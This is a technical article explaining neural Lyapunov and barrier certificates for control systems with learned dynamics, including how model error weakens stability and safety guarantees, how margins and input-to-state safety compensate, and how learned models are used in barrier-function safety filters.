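# Neural Lyapunov and Barrier Certificates for Systems with Learned Dynamics

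## What a certificate proves and which system it is about

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state that proves something about the system's whole future from inequalities that concern one state at a time. A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen resting point, and a barrier function proves safety, meaning that the system never enters a forbidden set of states. Lyapunov functions date from the late nineteenth century. Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates of both kinds, mostly for robots and vehicles whose equations are too complicated for older methods.

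The proof requires the system's equations of motion. When these are unknown, engineers fit another network to recorded data and check the inequalities on that network. The resulting theorem is about the learned model, and how much of it carries over to the real system depends on how accurate the model is.

### States, inputs and dynamics

Take a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. Its state x consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the upright position and the angular speed ω. The input u is the motor's torque. With mass m, rod length ℓ, gravity g and friction coefficient b, mechanics gives

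dθ/dt = ω

mℓ² dω/dt = mgℓ sin θ − bω + u

These lines are one case of the general continuous-time form ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the state's rate of change and f is the dynamics. Many papers instead work in discrete time, x′ = f(x, u), where f returns the state one time step later. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) simulates this same pendulum with 0.01-second time steps.

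A controller is a rule u = π(x) that picks the input from the state. Substituting it into the dynamics gives a closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), with no free input. An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop remains at rest, so ẋ = 0 in continuous time and x′ = x in discrete time. By convention, it is at the origin. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay arbitrarily close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Richards and colleagues capped the motor's torque, so their pendulum cannot recover once it tips past a certain angle. Its region of attraction is therefore limited, and the practical aim is to certify as much of it as possible.

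### The Lyapunov conditions

A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the equilibrium if

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 at every other state of the region

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 at every other state of the region

The left side of the last line is the Lie derivative, the gradient of V times the dynamics. It is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. In discrete time the condition becomes V(x′) < V(x).

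The usual picture is of energy that drains away until the system comes to rest. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) uses a version of the following proof. Suppose a trajectory stays inside a bounded region but never enters some small ball around the equilibrium. On the part of the region outside the ball, V falls at no less than some fixed rate d, because a continuous function that is negative everywhere on a closed and bounded set stays a fixed distance below zero. After time t, V has fallen by at least d·t, so it would eventually become negative, which would violate the second condition. The trajectory therefore enters the ball, however small the ball is.

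For the pendulum, suppose the controller applies u = −2mgℓ sin θ. This reverses the pull of gravity, so the upright pendulum moves exactly as a hanging one would. A natural candidate is the energy of that hanging pendulum, V = ½mℓ²ω² + mgℓ(1 − cos θ). Its Lie derivative is −bω², because friction drains the energy. But −bω² is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, even at a tilt. The energy therefore meets only the weaker condition "never increases", which proves that the pendulum stays near upright but not that it settles there. Adding a small term that combines angle and speed fixes this.

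### Why the certified region is a level set

Checking the inequalities over a box of states does not prove that the whole box is safe, because the pendulum can leave it. Suppose the box covers angles up to 1 radian and speeds up to 1 radian per second in either direction. A pendulum with a 1 kg mass and a 1 m rod starts at 0.99 radians, moving outwards at 0.9 radians per second. V never increases in the box, but the pendulum leaves it after about a hundredth of a second and reaches states where the inequalities have not been checked.

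The guarantee covers a level set, meaning all states with V(x) ≤ c, provided the set lies entirely inside the checked domain. A trajectory could leave the set only if V rose above c, and V does not rise anywhere in the domain. Trajectories that start in the set therefore never leave it, a property called forward invariance. In the example, the largest level set around the upright position that fits in the box has c = 0.5 and reaches about 18 degrees of tilt, while the box reaches 57 degrees.

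*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) proves the Lyapunov conditions for a pendulum within distance 6 of the origin. It compares this with the region of attraction from a polynomial method, an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The two figures measure different things, because 6 is the radius of the checked domain and the region of attraction, by the paper's own definition, is only a level set inside that domain.

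### The barrier conditions

Stability alone does not keep a system out of trouble. As Chang and colleagues note, a system can stray a long way before it comes back. A barrier certificate, in the definition of Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, separates all unsafe states from all states the system can reach. In one common form, a function h does this if

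h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state

h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some fixed α > 0

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to take h from zero or above to below zero. At h = 0 the last condition reads "h does not decrease", which blocks the crossing. Further inside the safe set h may shrink, but no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), a quantity that never reaches zero if it starts above it. A larger α lets the system approach the boundary faster. (Some authors flip the sign of h, so that the safe set has h ≤ 0.)

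The pendulum's energy V failed as a strict Lyapunov function, but it can be used to build a barrier function. Suppose every tilt beyond 0.4 radians is unsafe and the pendulum starts with V ≤ 0.5. Then h = 0.5 − V is non-negative at the start and negative at every unsafe tilt. Its Lie derivative is bω², which is never below −αh while h ≥ 0. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, point out that the level sets of every Lyapunov function yield a family of barrier functions in this way.

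Both certificates also have a version for systems whose controller has not yet been chosen. A control Lyapunov function or control barrier function requires only that, at each state, some allowed input satisfies the inequality. The controller then picks such an input while the system runs.

A valid certificate proves the claim, but for nonlinear systems, failing to find one does not show whether the system is safe, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) stress in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*.

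### Why networks, and why samples are no proof

Most systems, unlike the pendulum, have no candidate that comes from physics. A stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function, which standard software can compute. For polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares programming finds polynomial certificates by convex optimisation, but Dawson and colleagues report that the computation required grows exponentially with the degree, and that the problem is no longer convex when the controller is also unknown. Chang and colleagues also cite results that some very simple systems are globally stable but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

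Richards and colleagues compared three Lyapunov candidates on the pendulum with capped torque. The quadratic candidate had ellipsoidal level sets, which could not match the true region of attraction because that region is not an ellipsoid. The sum-of-squares candidate, a sixth-degree polynomial, certified only a small set because the method could not represent the torque cap and so optimised V for a pendulum without one. This is an early and fairly clear example of a certificate tuned to the wrong dynamics. The third candidate, a neural network with three layers of 64 units, fitted its level set to the shape of the true region and covered most of it. They had estimated the true region by simulating from a grid of states.

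The training program draws states at random, measures how much V violates each condition at each state, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average violation. Dawson and colleagues trained a pendulum certificate on 10,000 such states. An average of zero means no violation at those states, which they call only statistical evidence because the conditions must also hold at the uncountably many states in between. In two dimensions, 10,000 points make a 100-by-100 grid, but in ten they allow fewer than three points per axis. Pauli and Barreau likewise searched random points for violations of the control Lyapunov condition, found none, and state that this is not a formal certificate.

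A proof must also cover the states between sampled points. Richards and colleagues required V to fall at every grid point by a margin large enough to cover the fastest possible change between neighbouring points. Chang and colleagues used a solver that searches the whole domain for violations and returns any it finds as new training data. Even then, the verifier usually skips a small ball around the equilibrium, because V and its rate of change both go to zero there, which causes numerical problems. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) shows a trained function that passed verification but is not a control Lyapunov function, because it violates the decrease condition inside the skipped ball.

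### How the field began

Dawson and colleagues trace neural certificates to a 1994 proposal by Prokhorov and to Serpen, who in 2005 framed the search as minimising a loss. Neither demonstrated a learned certificate, but Noroozi and colleagues did in 2008, for systems of two and three dimensions. Little happened for the next decade. In 2018, Richards and colleagues revived the idea for a controller fixed in advance, growing the certified level set outwards from the equilibrium. In 2019, Chang and colleagues became the first to train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Work on barrier functions and systems of many robots followed quickly, and by 2022 there was enough for Dawson and colleagues to survey. Richards, Chang and their colleagues all had access to the true dynamics. Chang and colleagues gave their solver the equations. Richards and colleagues needed only inputs and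 outputs, but they could query the simulated pendulum at any state.

### When the dynamics are themselves learned

Now let f be unknown, and let f̂ be a model fitted to data. Of the three Lyapunov conditions only the last contains the dynamics. The other two can hold by design: Pauli and Barreau, for instance, use a network architecture that is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else for any setting of its weights. The same goes for barriers, where the first two conditions concern only h and two sets of states. So the model enters through a single inequality. The verifier confirms that ∇V · f̂ is negative, and the real system obeys

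∇V · f = ∇V · f̂ + ∇V · (f − f̂)

The difference f − f̂ is the residual, which the verifier has not checked. On the real pendulum, any torque that the model leaves out adds a term to the friction term −bω² in the derivative of V, and a large enough torque in the direction of motion makes V rise.

The residual vanishes when the data determine f exactly. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) assumes that f is an unknown matrix times a known list of functions, which for the pendulum would include ω, sin θ and u. If the measurements are exact and sufficiently varied, linear algebra recovers the matrix exactly, so f̂ = f and an inequality proved for the model also holds for the real system. The paper treats noisy data separately, under stricter conditions. A neural model comes with no such list, and no finite data set determines it exactly. A proof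 about the real system then needs another way to account for the residual, which depends on how the engineers combine model and certificate.

The simplest approach is to fit the model first and certify afterwards. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains the dynamics, then the controller, then the barrier, freezing each part before starting the next. This lets engineers test each part separately. But the barrier's training labels come from manoeuvres simulated through the learned dynamics, so an error in the model affects the barrier's training data as well as the inequality. Zhou and colleagues used this approach with a neural model in 2022. As *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) recounts, they extended the certificate to the true system with Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function can change between nearby states.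 Samari and colleagues consider the mismatch between model and system hard to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems.

Other methods train the model and certificate together. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) alternates between updating V with the dynamics model frozen and updating the model with V frozen, penalising both prediction error and any failure of V to decrease. After training, the Lyapunov conditions hold for most but not all training samples, so a correction shrinks the model's prediction at each state until V decreases enough. Joint training can alter the model to fit the certificate, in which case their agreement is partly a product of the training. *LILAD* assumes that every real system in the family it studies is globally exponentially stable. V therefore imposes on the model a property already assumed of the system, and can't serve as evidence that the system has it.

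One can go further and build the model so that it cannot violate the certificate. In Kolter and Manek's 2019 method, as Pauli and Barreau describe it, a network proposes a direction of motion, and a projection removes just enough of its uphill component that V always decreases. For linear models, the counterpart is a constraint that keeps every eigenvalue of the matrix below one in magnitude. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues explain this constraint in their 2025 tutorial, *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*. The model's stability then needs no verifier, but it gives no information about the real system, since the construction would return a stable model with a valid certificate even for data from an unstable machine. Pauli and Barreau use the construction differently. Their dynamics are known, and they train a controller until the actual closed loop comes close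 to a stable surrogate. Their global stability theorem applies only if, outside a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, the remaining discrepancy between the two is everywhere smaller than the prescribed rate of decrease, which still has to be verified after training.

The last arrangement uses no learned model. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) constructs barrier functions directly from sampled one-step transitions of the real system, assuming that its dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. Without f̂, there is no residual to bound. But the data cover only finitely many states, so the guarantee still requires a limit on how sharply the true dynamics can change between them.

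## How an error in the model weakens a certificate

Suppose a verifier has confirmed that V decreases along the learned model f̂. Along the real system f, the rate of change of V differs by ∇V · (f − f̂), and nobody knows this term state by state. What engineers can obtain, by methods that a later section covers, is a number ε that the size of the residual never exceeds on the region. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

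∇V · f ≤ ∇V · f̂ + ‖∇V‖ ε

The two sides are equal when the residual has its full size and points along the gradient of V, so engineers who know only the size of the error cannot improve this bound. Often they know a little more. In the pendulum, for example, dθ/dt = ω by definition, so the model can be wrong only about the acceleration, and only the slope of V in the ω direction multiplies the error.

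Dividing the inequality by the gradient's length turns it into a condition on speed. The level sets of V are nested around the equilibrium, and −∇V · f̂ / ‖∇V‖ is the speed at which the model's state crosses them inwards. V decreases for the real system wherever this speed exceeds ε. Multiplying V by ten multiplies both its rate of decrease and its gradient by ten, so the speed and the model error that the certificate can tolerate stay the same.

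For a barrier function the signs are reversed: ∇h · f ≥ ∇h · f̂ − ‖∇h‖ ε.

### Certifying with a margin

The direct remedy is to verify a stricter inequality than the theorem requires. Suppose ‖f − f̂‖ ≤ ε and ‖∇V‖ ≤ L on the region. If the verifier confirms ∇V · f̂ ≤ −β with a margin β > Lε, then ∇V · f is negative, and the certificate holds for the real system even though the verifier checked only the learned one. For a barrier h with ‖∇h‖ ≤ L, the verifier must confirm ∇h · f̂ ≥ −αh + β, and β = Lε is enough.

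Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, certified three small systems in this way. For one of them, a unicycle that must follow a path, they bounded the model's error by about 0.0223 and the gradient of V by 4.43. The product is 0.099, just under the margin of 0.1 that they gave the solver. They also added the gradient's size to the training loss, because a steep V needs a larger margin.

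Requiring a margin shrinks the region that can be certified. Wherever the model's state moves inwards more slowly than ε, the margin condition fails even though the plain Lyapunov condition holds. The pendulum's energy function from the previous section is an extreme case. It cannot satisfy the condition with any positive margin, because it does not decrease at all while the pendulum is momentarily still.

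### A barrier without a margin

Now suppose that the verifier has confirmed only the bare barrier inequality, ∇h · f̂ ≥ −αh. The real system then satisfies

∇h · f ≥ −αh − Lε

On the boundary, where h = 0, the right side is −Lε, so h may fall and the state may leave the certified set. Once h is negative, −αh is positive and offsets part of −Lε. At h = −Lε/α the two terms cancel, and h can fall no further. The real system therefore stays in the larger set h ≥ −Lε/α. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models that work on a compressed version of the state, and the case here is the one with no compression.

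The argument needs the model's inequality, the error bound ε and the gradient bound L to hold on the whole larger set, so checking a barrier only where h ≥ 0 is not enough. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give an example of how the inequality can fail where h < 0. Their function follows a sine curve down to h = −1 and is flat from there on. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the inequality would require 0 ≥ α, which is false. A network whose output saturates would have the same defect.

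For example, h = 1 − x² marks |x| ≤ 1 as safe. Its gradient has length 2 at the boundary, so with α = 1 and ε = 0.1, keeping the real system within |x| ≤ 1 takes a margin of 0.2. The model f̂ = −x has more than this margin, because it moves inwards at speed 1 at the boundary. A model that only just satisfies the inequality near x = 1 has no margin. This model is f̂ = (1 − x²)/(2x), which drifts up to the boundary and stops there. Safety filters tend to produce such behaviour, since they override the normal controller only as far as the inequality requires. If the real system moves outwards 0.1 faster than this model, it comes to rest at about x = 1.105, outside the safe set.

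The formula gives the same number if L is the gradient bound on the larger set. At |x| = 1.105 the gradient has length 2.21, so h can fall to −0.221, which equals 1 − 1.105². Using L = 2, the bound on the original set, would give a limit of 1.095, which the real system would exceed.

If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the overshoot is harmless. Otherwise the designer can start from a smaller set by replacing h with h − Lε/α. In the example, with L = 2, the new barrier is 0.8 − x², which keeps the model within |x| ≤ 0.894 and the real system within |x| ≤ 1. The shifted barrier must satisfy ∇h · f̂ ≥ −αh + Lε, which is the original inequality with the margin Lε added. The verifier has to check this new inequality separately, because the original does not imply it.

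A larger α also reduces the overshoot. But it requires the model to return faster from outside the certified set, at a rate of at least α|h|, and a motor may not be strong enough to do that.

### A Lyapunov function without a margin

For stability, suppose the model satisfies ∇V · f̂ ≤ −λV, so that V decays at a rate λ or faster. The real system satisfies the same inequality with Lε added to the right side. Lutkus and colleagues solve it and obtain

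V(t) ≤ (V(0) − Lε/λ) e^(−λt) + Lε/λ

The first term decays to zero but the second remains, so the state approaches the set where V ≤ Lε/λ and may keep moving inside it forever. Control theorists call this practical stability. The theorem guarantees nothing if the error is so large that Lε/λ exceeds the largest level of V whose set fits in the checked domain.

In one dimension, let f̂ = −x, V = x² and ε = 0.1. Along the real system, V changes at a rate of at most −2x² + 0.2|x|, which is negative only for |x| above 0.1. No other choice of V could guarantee a smaller bound on |x|, because the error bound allows f = −x + 0.1, which comes to rest at x = 0.1. The formula from Lutkus and colleagues gives a looser bound. On the domain |x| ≤ 1, L = 2 and λ = 2, so the formula guarantees only V ≤ 0.1, or |x| ≤ 0.316. It is loose because L is the steepest slope of V anywhere in the domain, while V is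 much flatter near the origin. Once the state is close to |x| ≤ 0.316, one can repeat the argument there with a smaller L, and further repetitions on the resulting sets make the bounds converge to 0.1.

The pendulum behaves the same way. If its mass is 1 kg, its rod is 1 m long and the model omits a constant torque of 0.5 newton metres, the controller from the previous section brings it to rest about 3 degrees from upright.

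### Why a constant margin fails near the equilibrium

A fixed margin β cannot hold all the way to the equilibrium, whatever the size of the error. V has its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, and the model is at rest there, so f̂ is zero too. Their product therefore approaches zero near the equilibrium and rises above −β. In the example, −2x² ≤ −0.2 fails for |x| below 0.316. Zhou and colleagues state their margin condition for every state except the equilibrium, and no smooth V can satisfy that condition. Their solver query, however, leaves out a ball around the origin, and the condition can hold outside that ball.

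To cover the inside of the ball, the proof also assumes that the linearisation of the real system at the origin (its best linear approximation there) is known exactly. Standard methods then yield a linear controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function that proves convergence from some neighbourhood of the origin. The excluded ball must fit inside a level set of the neural V, and that level set must fit inside this neighbourhood. A trajectory from further out descends through the level sets of V until it reaches the one around the ball. It may then pass in and out of the ball, but it cannot leave the level set, so the quadratic function proves that it converges.

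This works only if the linearisation of the otherwise unknown system is known and the quadratic function is valid for the controller that actually runs near the origin. Zhou and colleagues start their neural controller from the linear one but then keep training its gains, so the second condition needs a separate check.

The error bound can instead shrink with the state. If the residual is at most c|x|, then in the example V changes at a rate of at most −2x² + 2cx², which is negative at every x except zero when c is below 1. The real system then converges to the equilibrium itself. *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses such proportional bounds to prove asymptotic stability for controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead through a learned model. An earlier version of the work proved only practical stability.

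A proportional bound requires the model to be exact at the origin, which is easy to arrange because the engineers chose the equilibrium and can build it into the model. Making c small is harder, because the slopes of f̂ at the origin must match those of f to within c. This remedy therefore also needs the linearisation, though only approximately. Far from the origin, c|x| can become very pessimistic, so *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (2025) assumes a uniform bound alongside the proportional one. It shows that if both are tight enough, a controller designed on the model makes the real system asymptotically stable. *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models* (2026) shows that as the error shrinks, convergence becomes as fast as it would be with a perfect model. Both papers prove only that some sufficiently small error is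 enough, so an engineer with a particular network still has to work out whether its error is small enough.

### Discrete time, and why the error does not build up

In discrete time the state jumps, and the slope of V at the starting point no longer determines how much V changes. The argument instead compares V at two possible landing points, the one the model predicts and the one the real system reaches. If L is now the Lipschitz constant of V, the most that V can change per unit of distance, then

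V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + Lε

Here ε bounds the error in the next state, so it is a distance, where in continuous time it was a velocity. Suppose that the model multiplies V by at most ρ < 1 at each step. Lutkus and colleagues show that after t steps the real system has

V ≤ ρ^t V(0) + Lε/(1 − ρ)

If the model is x′ = 0.9x, with V = |x| and a one-step error of at most 0.01, the real state ends up within 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 of the origin. A barrier certificate weakens in a similar way. Suppose the model satisfies h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) with 0 < α ≤ 1, h has Lipschitz constant L, and the one-step error is at most ε. Then a real trajectory that starts with h ≥ −Lε/α never falls below that level.

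The last term in the bound on V is the sum of a geometric series. Each step adds at most Lε, and each later step multiplies that contribution by ρ. Because ρ is less than 1, the contributions shrink geometrically, and their sum stays below a fixed limit however many steps the system takes.

Errors can accumulate when the model predicts a trajectory, because a simulation feeds the model its own output, so the second step starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. If f̂ has Lipschitz constant K, each step can multiply the gap between the simulated and real states by K and add up to ε. For K = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the gap after 50 steps is 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error. K can exceed 1 even for a stable system, because two trajectories may separate for a while before both converge. The certificate avoids this accumulation because its inequality covers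 every state in the region. The inequality therefore applies from whatever state the real system has reached, and the model only has to be accurate over one step. The real system must stay in the region where ε is valid, which the forward-invariant level set guarantees.

Model error can accumulate again when a controller plans several steps ahead through a learned model. In *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) combine a neural Lyapunov function V with a controller that plans N steps ahead. Their result tolerates a one-step model error up to a limit that is divided by the dynamics' Lipschitz constant for each extra planning step. If that constant is 2, each added step halves the permitted error. This is one reason they designed the controller to work with a one-step horizon, using V to account for what happens after that step.

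### Input-to-state stability and safety

All these results fit into an older theory, which treats the residual as a disturbance d acting on the model, so that ẋ = f̂ + d. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) defines a system as input-to-state stable if the distance of its state from the origin never exceeds the larger of two quantities. One depends on the starting state and fades with time, and the other depends only on the largest size of the disturbance and is zero when there is no disturbance. A system has this property exactly when there is a function V whose rate of change is at most −a(|x|) + g(|d|), where a and g are increasing functions that start from zero. The inequality V̇ ≤ −λV + Lε has this form.

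Stability without disturbances does not imply input-to-state stability. Sontag's counterexample is ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)d. With d = 0 the state decays exponentially, but with d = 1 it grows to infinity. The state can grow without limit even when the disturbance decays to zero. For example, if d = 1/√(2t + 2) and the state starts at √2, then x = √(2t + 2). The disturbance is multiplied by x² + 1, so an error that is small at the origin becomes large further out, and no single ε bounds it for all x. On |x| ≤ 1 the product is at most 2|d|, and for |d| below 0.5 the system cannot leave that interval. A certificate that relies on a learned model is therefore normally local, holding only in a region where the model's error has a known bound.

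Sontag also describes a fix for the counterexample, which arises when a controller for ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u cancels the unwanted terms exactly. Adding −x to the control input introduces a term −x³ into the dynamics. This term grows faster than the x² multiplying the disturbance, so the system becomes input-to-state stable. A 1989 theorem of his shows that such a redesign exists for every system of this type that some feedback can stabilise globally. A system is input-to-state stable exactly when it tolerates every disturbance smaller than some function of |x| that is zero at the origin and grows without limit. This equivalence explains the proportional error bounds.

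Kolathaya and Ames extend the idea to barriers. A set is input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set, h ≥ −γ(‖d‖), is forward invariant, where γ increases from zero with the size of the disturbance. For the residual of a learned model, γ is the overshoot Lε/α. Their example is ẋ = −x + x²u, with safe set x ≤ 2. The system is safe with no input, but a constant disturbance d = 1 on the input drives the state from x = 2 to infinity. With the controller u = −x², the theorem guarantees x ≤ 2 + d²/4, so the same disturbance cannot take the state past 2.25.

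Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, explain why the larger set exists. If the barrier inequality also holds in an open region around the safe set, states in that region are drawn back toward the set. Under mild conditions, this makes the safe set asymptotically stable, with the negated barrier function −h as its Lyapunov function outside the set. The safe set then has the same kind of robustness to model error as an asymptotically stable equilibrium. It remains invariant under a sufficiently small error that vanishes at its boundary, but if the error does not vanish there, only an enlarged set is guaranteed to be invariant.

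This theory is in practical use. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) counts unmodelled effects among the disturbances it is meant to handle, and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the theory to humanoid robots. In the humanoid work, as in that of Kolathaya and Ames, the disturbance is added to the input, so the controller can counteract it directly. But a learned model's error may act in directions that the motors cannot directly affect, and only the margin helps against error in those directions.

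Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, apply the same margin to barriers computed from only a few numbers, which an encoder network extracts from the full state. The margin is σ = Lγ/α, where γ is the model's error in predicting how those numbers change. They stress that a lower bound of −σ on the barrier's value is a robustness guarantee, which becomes a safety guarantee only once the designer has built σ into the barrier. They tested 30 encoders on a simulated cart with a pole, training them to preserve the cart's position. The estimated margins left something to certify for only 3 of the encoders at α = 1, and for all 30 at α = 8. They also construct a system whose encoder discards an unstable coordinate that safety depends on. The model error in this system is zero while the real state becomes arbitrarily unsafe, and no certificate computed from the encoder's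 output can transfer to the real system.

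## Control-affine neural models for barrier-function filters

The margins in the previous section apply to a closed loop whose controller is already fixed. With a control barrier function, the input still has to be chosen, usually by a safety filter, a small program that runs between the ordinary controller and the motors. The filter passes on the desired input if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that does. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) demonstrated such a filter on a rebuilt Segway that had to stay within 15 degrees of upright.

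A learned model used in a filter, unlike one used with a fixed controller, must predict the effect of inputs that the ordinary controller did not choose and may never have chosen during data collection.

### The filter as a quadratic program

At each instant, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h · f̂(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where u_des is the desired input. The objective is quadratic in u. If the constraint is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which solvers can handle at every control step. For the constraint to be linear whatever the barrier, the model must be control-affine:

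f̂(x, u) = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u

Here f̂(x) is the motion without any input, and the matrix ĝ(x) gives the effect of each input on each state variable. The pendulum has this form because torque adds to the other terms in the acceleration. Its input matrix is (0, 1/mℓ²).

Let p = ∇h · f̂(x) + αh(x) and w = ĝ(x)ᵀ∇h(x). The constraint is then p + w·u ≥ 0. If u_des violates it, the filter must add a correction d with w·d at least as large as the shortfall, −(p + w·u_des). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortest such correction points along w, and the solution is

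u = u_des + max(0, −(p + w·u_des)) w/‖w‖²

For example, let ẋ = x + u, h = 1 − x² and α = 1. At x = 0.5, these give p = 0.25 and w = −1, so the constraint p + wu ≥ 0 becomes u ≤ 0.25. The filter then reduces a desired input of 1 to 0.25. If w is zero and p is negative, no input satisfies the constraint.

Dawson and colleagues also describe a program that adds a Lyapunov inequality. A slack variable relaxes this second inequality, so the robot may stop making progress towards its goal to stay safe.

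### Training the two networks

One network outputs f̂(x) and another outputs ĝ(x). In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) train both on recorded transitions. The networks predict the next state as x + (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u)Δt from the recorded state x and input u, and training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and recorded next states. Drgoňa and colleagues describe two general ways to train such models. Engineers can compare predicted and recorded states, which requires differentiating through a numerical solver, or they can estimate ẋ from successive measurements and fit the networks to those estimates.

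Tayal and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. They learned the barrier directly from recordings, so only the filter used the learned dynamics model. With the true equations, 99.52% of episodes were safe, compared with 98.28% with the learned model. They describe the two results as close, but the share of unsafe episodes rose from 0.48% to 1.72%. When they also trained the barrier through the learned model, only 94.64% of episodes were safe. They state that the barrier is not a formally verified certificate and that the guarantees remain empirical.

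### Models that are not affine in the input

Tyre forces stop growing once a tyre begins to slip, so doubling the steering angle does not double the force. A network that takes both the state and the input can represent this saturation. But the inputs that satisfy the barrier inequality may then form a non-convex set, which a quadratic program cannot describe.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, solve the problem for networks of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They give each unit a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. They also linearize the barrier at the current state, and a mixed-integer solver then finds the globally optimal input. In tests without the safety constraint, a step took 0.36 seconds for a vehicle model with three layers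 of 50 units and 1.24 seconds with four layers. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of units, and many robots need a new input every few hundredths of a second. A follow-up, *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024), approximates the network and cuts the time by a factor of 10 to 100, but its predictions are less accurate. The approximation error caused a collision in one test with the plain safety constraint, so the method enforces a worst-case constraint instead.

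*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* keeps the quadratic program by treating u as part of the state and using the filter to compute v in u̇ = φ(x, u) + v, where φ steers u towards the desired input. The original inequality becomes a new barrier, h_e(x, u) = ∇h · f̂(x, u) + αh(x), which must stay non-negative. By the chain rule, v affects the rate of change of h_e only through ∇h · (∂f̂/∂u)v, which is linear in v however nonlinear the model is.

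The paper tested the filter in simulated races at 4 metres per second on 200 cluttered tracks not used for tuning. With the planner alone, the car hit something or left the track in 12 runs. Adding the filter prevented all of these failures, but stalled runs rose from 20 to 31 and successful runs only from 168 to 169. A conventional barrier filter, based on a simpler model that did not match the car's dynamics, was unsafe in 70 of the 200 runs.

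### Learning only the error in the barrier's derivative

Engineers often have an approximate model from mechanics, and the filter needs only the part of its error that affects h. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, write

ḣ = ∇h · (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + e₀(x) + e₁(x)·u

and train networks for e₀ and e₁ alone. For a Segway with four state variables and one motor, that is two numbers per state, where the full error in f̂ and ĝ has eight. The training data are values of h along recorded runs, differentiated numerically. The corrected derivative is still affine in u, so the filter remains a quadratic program. The drawback is that a different barrier needs new networks.

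Each new filter takes the system to states that earlier recordings did not cover. The method therefore alternates between running the system and retraining on all the data so far, and it shifts gradually from the old filter to the new one. In simulation, the Segway's mass and electrical parameters differed by up to 15% from those in the filter's model, and h fell below zero twice. After ten learning runs, h stayed positive. A physical Segway showed the same improvement after three runs. These were single demonstrations, and the method does not bound the remaining error.

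*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) derives a lower limit on h from the remaining error, much like the overshoot bound in the previous section. On a Segway, learning reduced the worst-case error, which tightened the limit. The experiment measured that error along a trajectory the Segway had already driven, so the limit may not hold on others.

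### Data from one controller cannot separate f̂ from ĝ

Suppose the true system is ẋ = x + u, so f = x and g = 1, and engineers record it under the controller u = −2x. Every measurement then satisfies ẋ = −x. The true model fits this data, but so does f̂ = −3x with ĝ = −1, as does any constant ĝ with f̂ = (2ĝ − 1)x. More recordings under the same controller do not narrow the choice, and all these models have zero error on test data from that controller.

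The two models disagree once the filter evaluates another input. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1 again, the true model gives the constraint u ≤ −1 at x = 1, while the false one gives u ≥ −3. If the desired input is 1, a filter using the false model allows it, and the system leaves the safe set at speed 2. If the desired input is −5, which would bring the system quickly back inside, the filter changes it in the wrong direction, raising it to −3.

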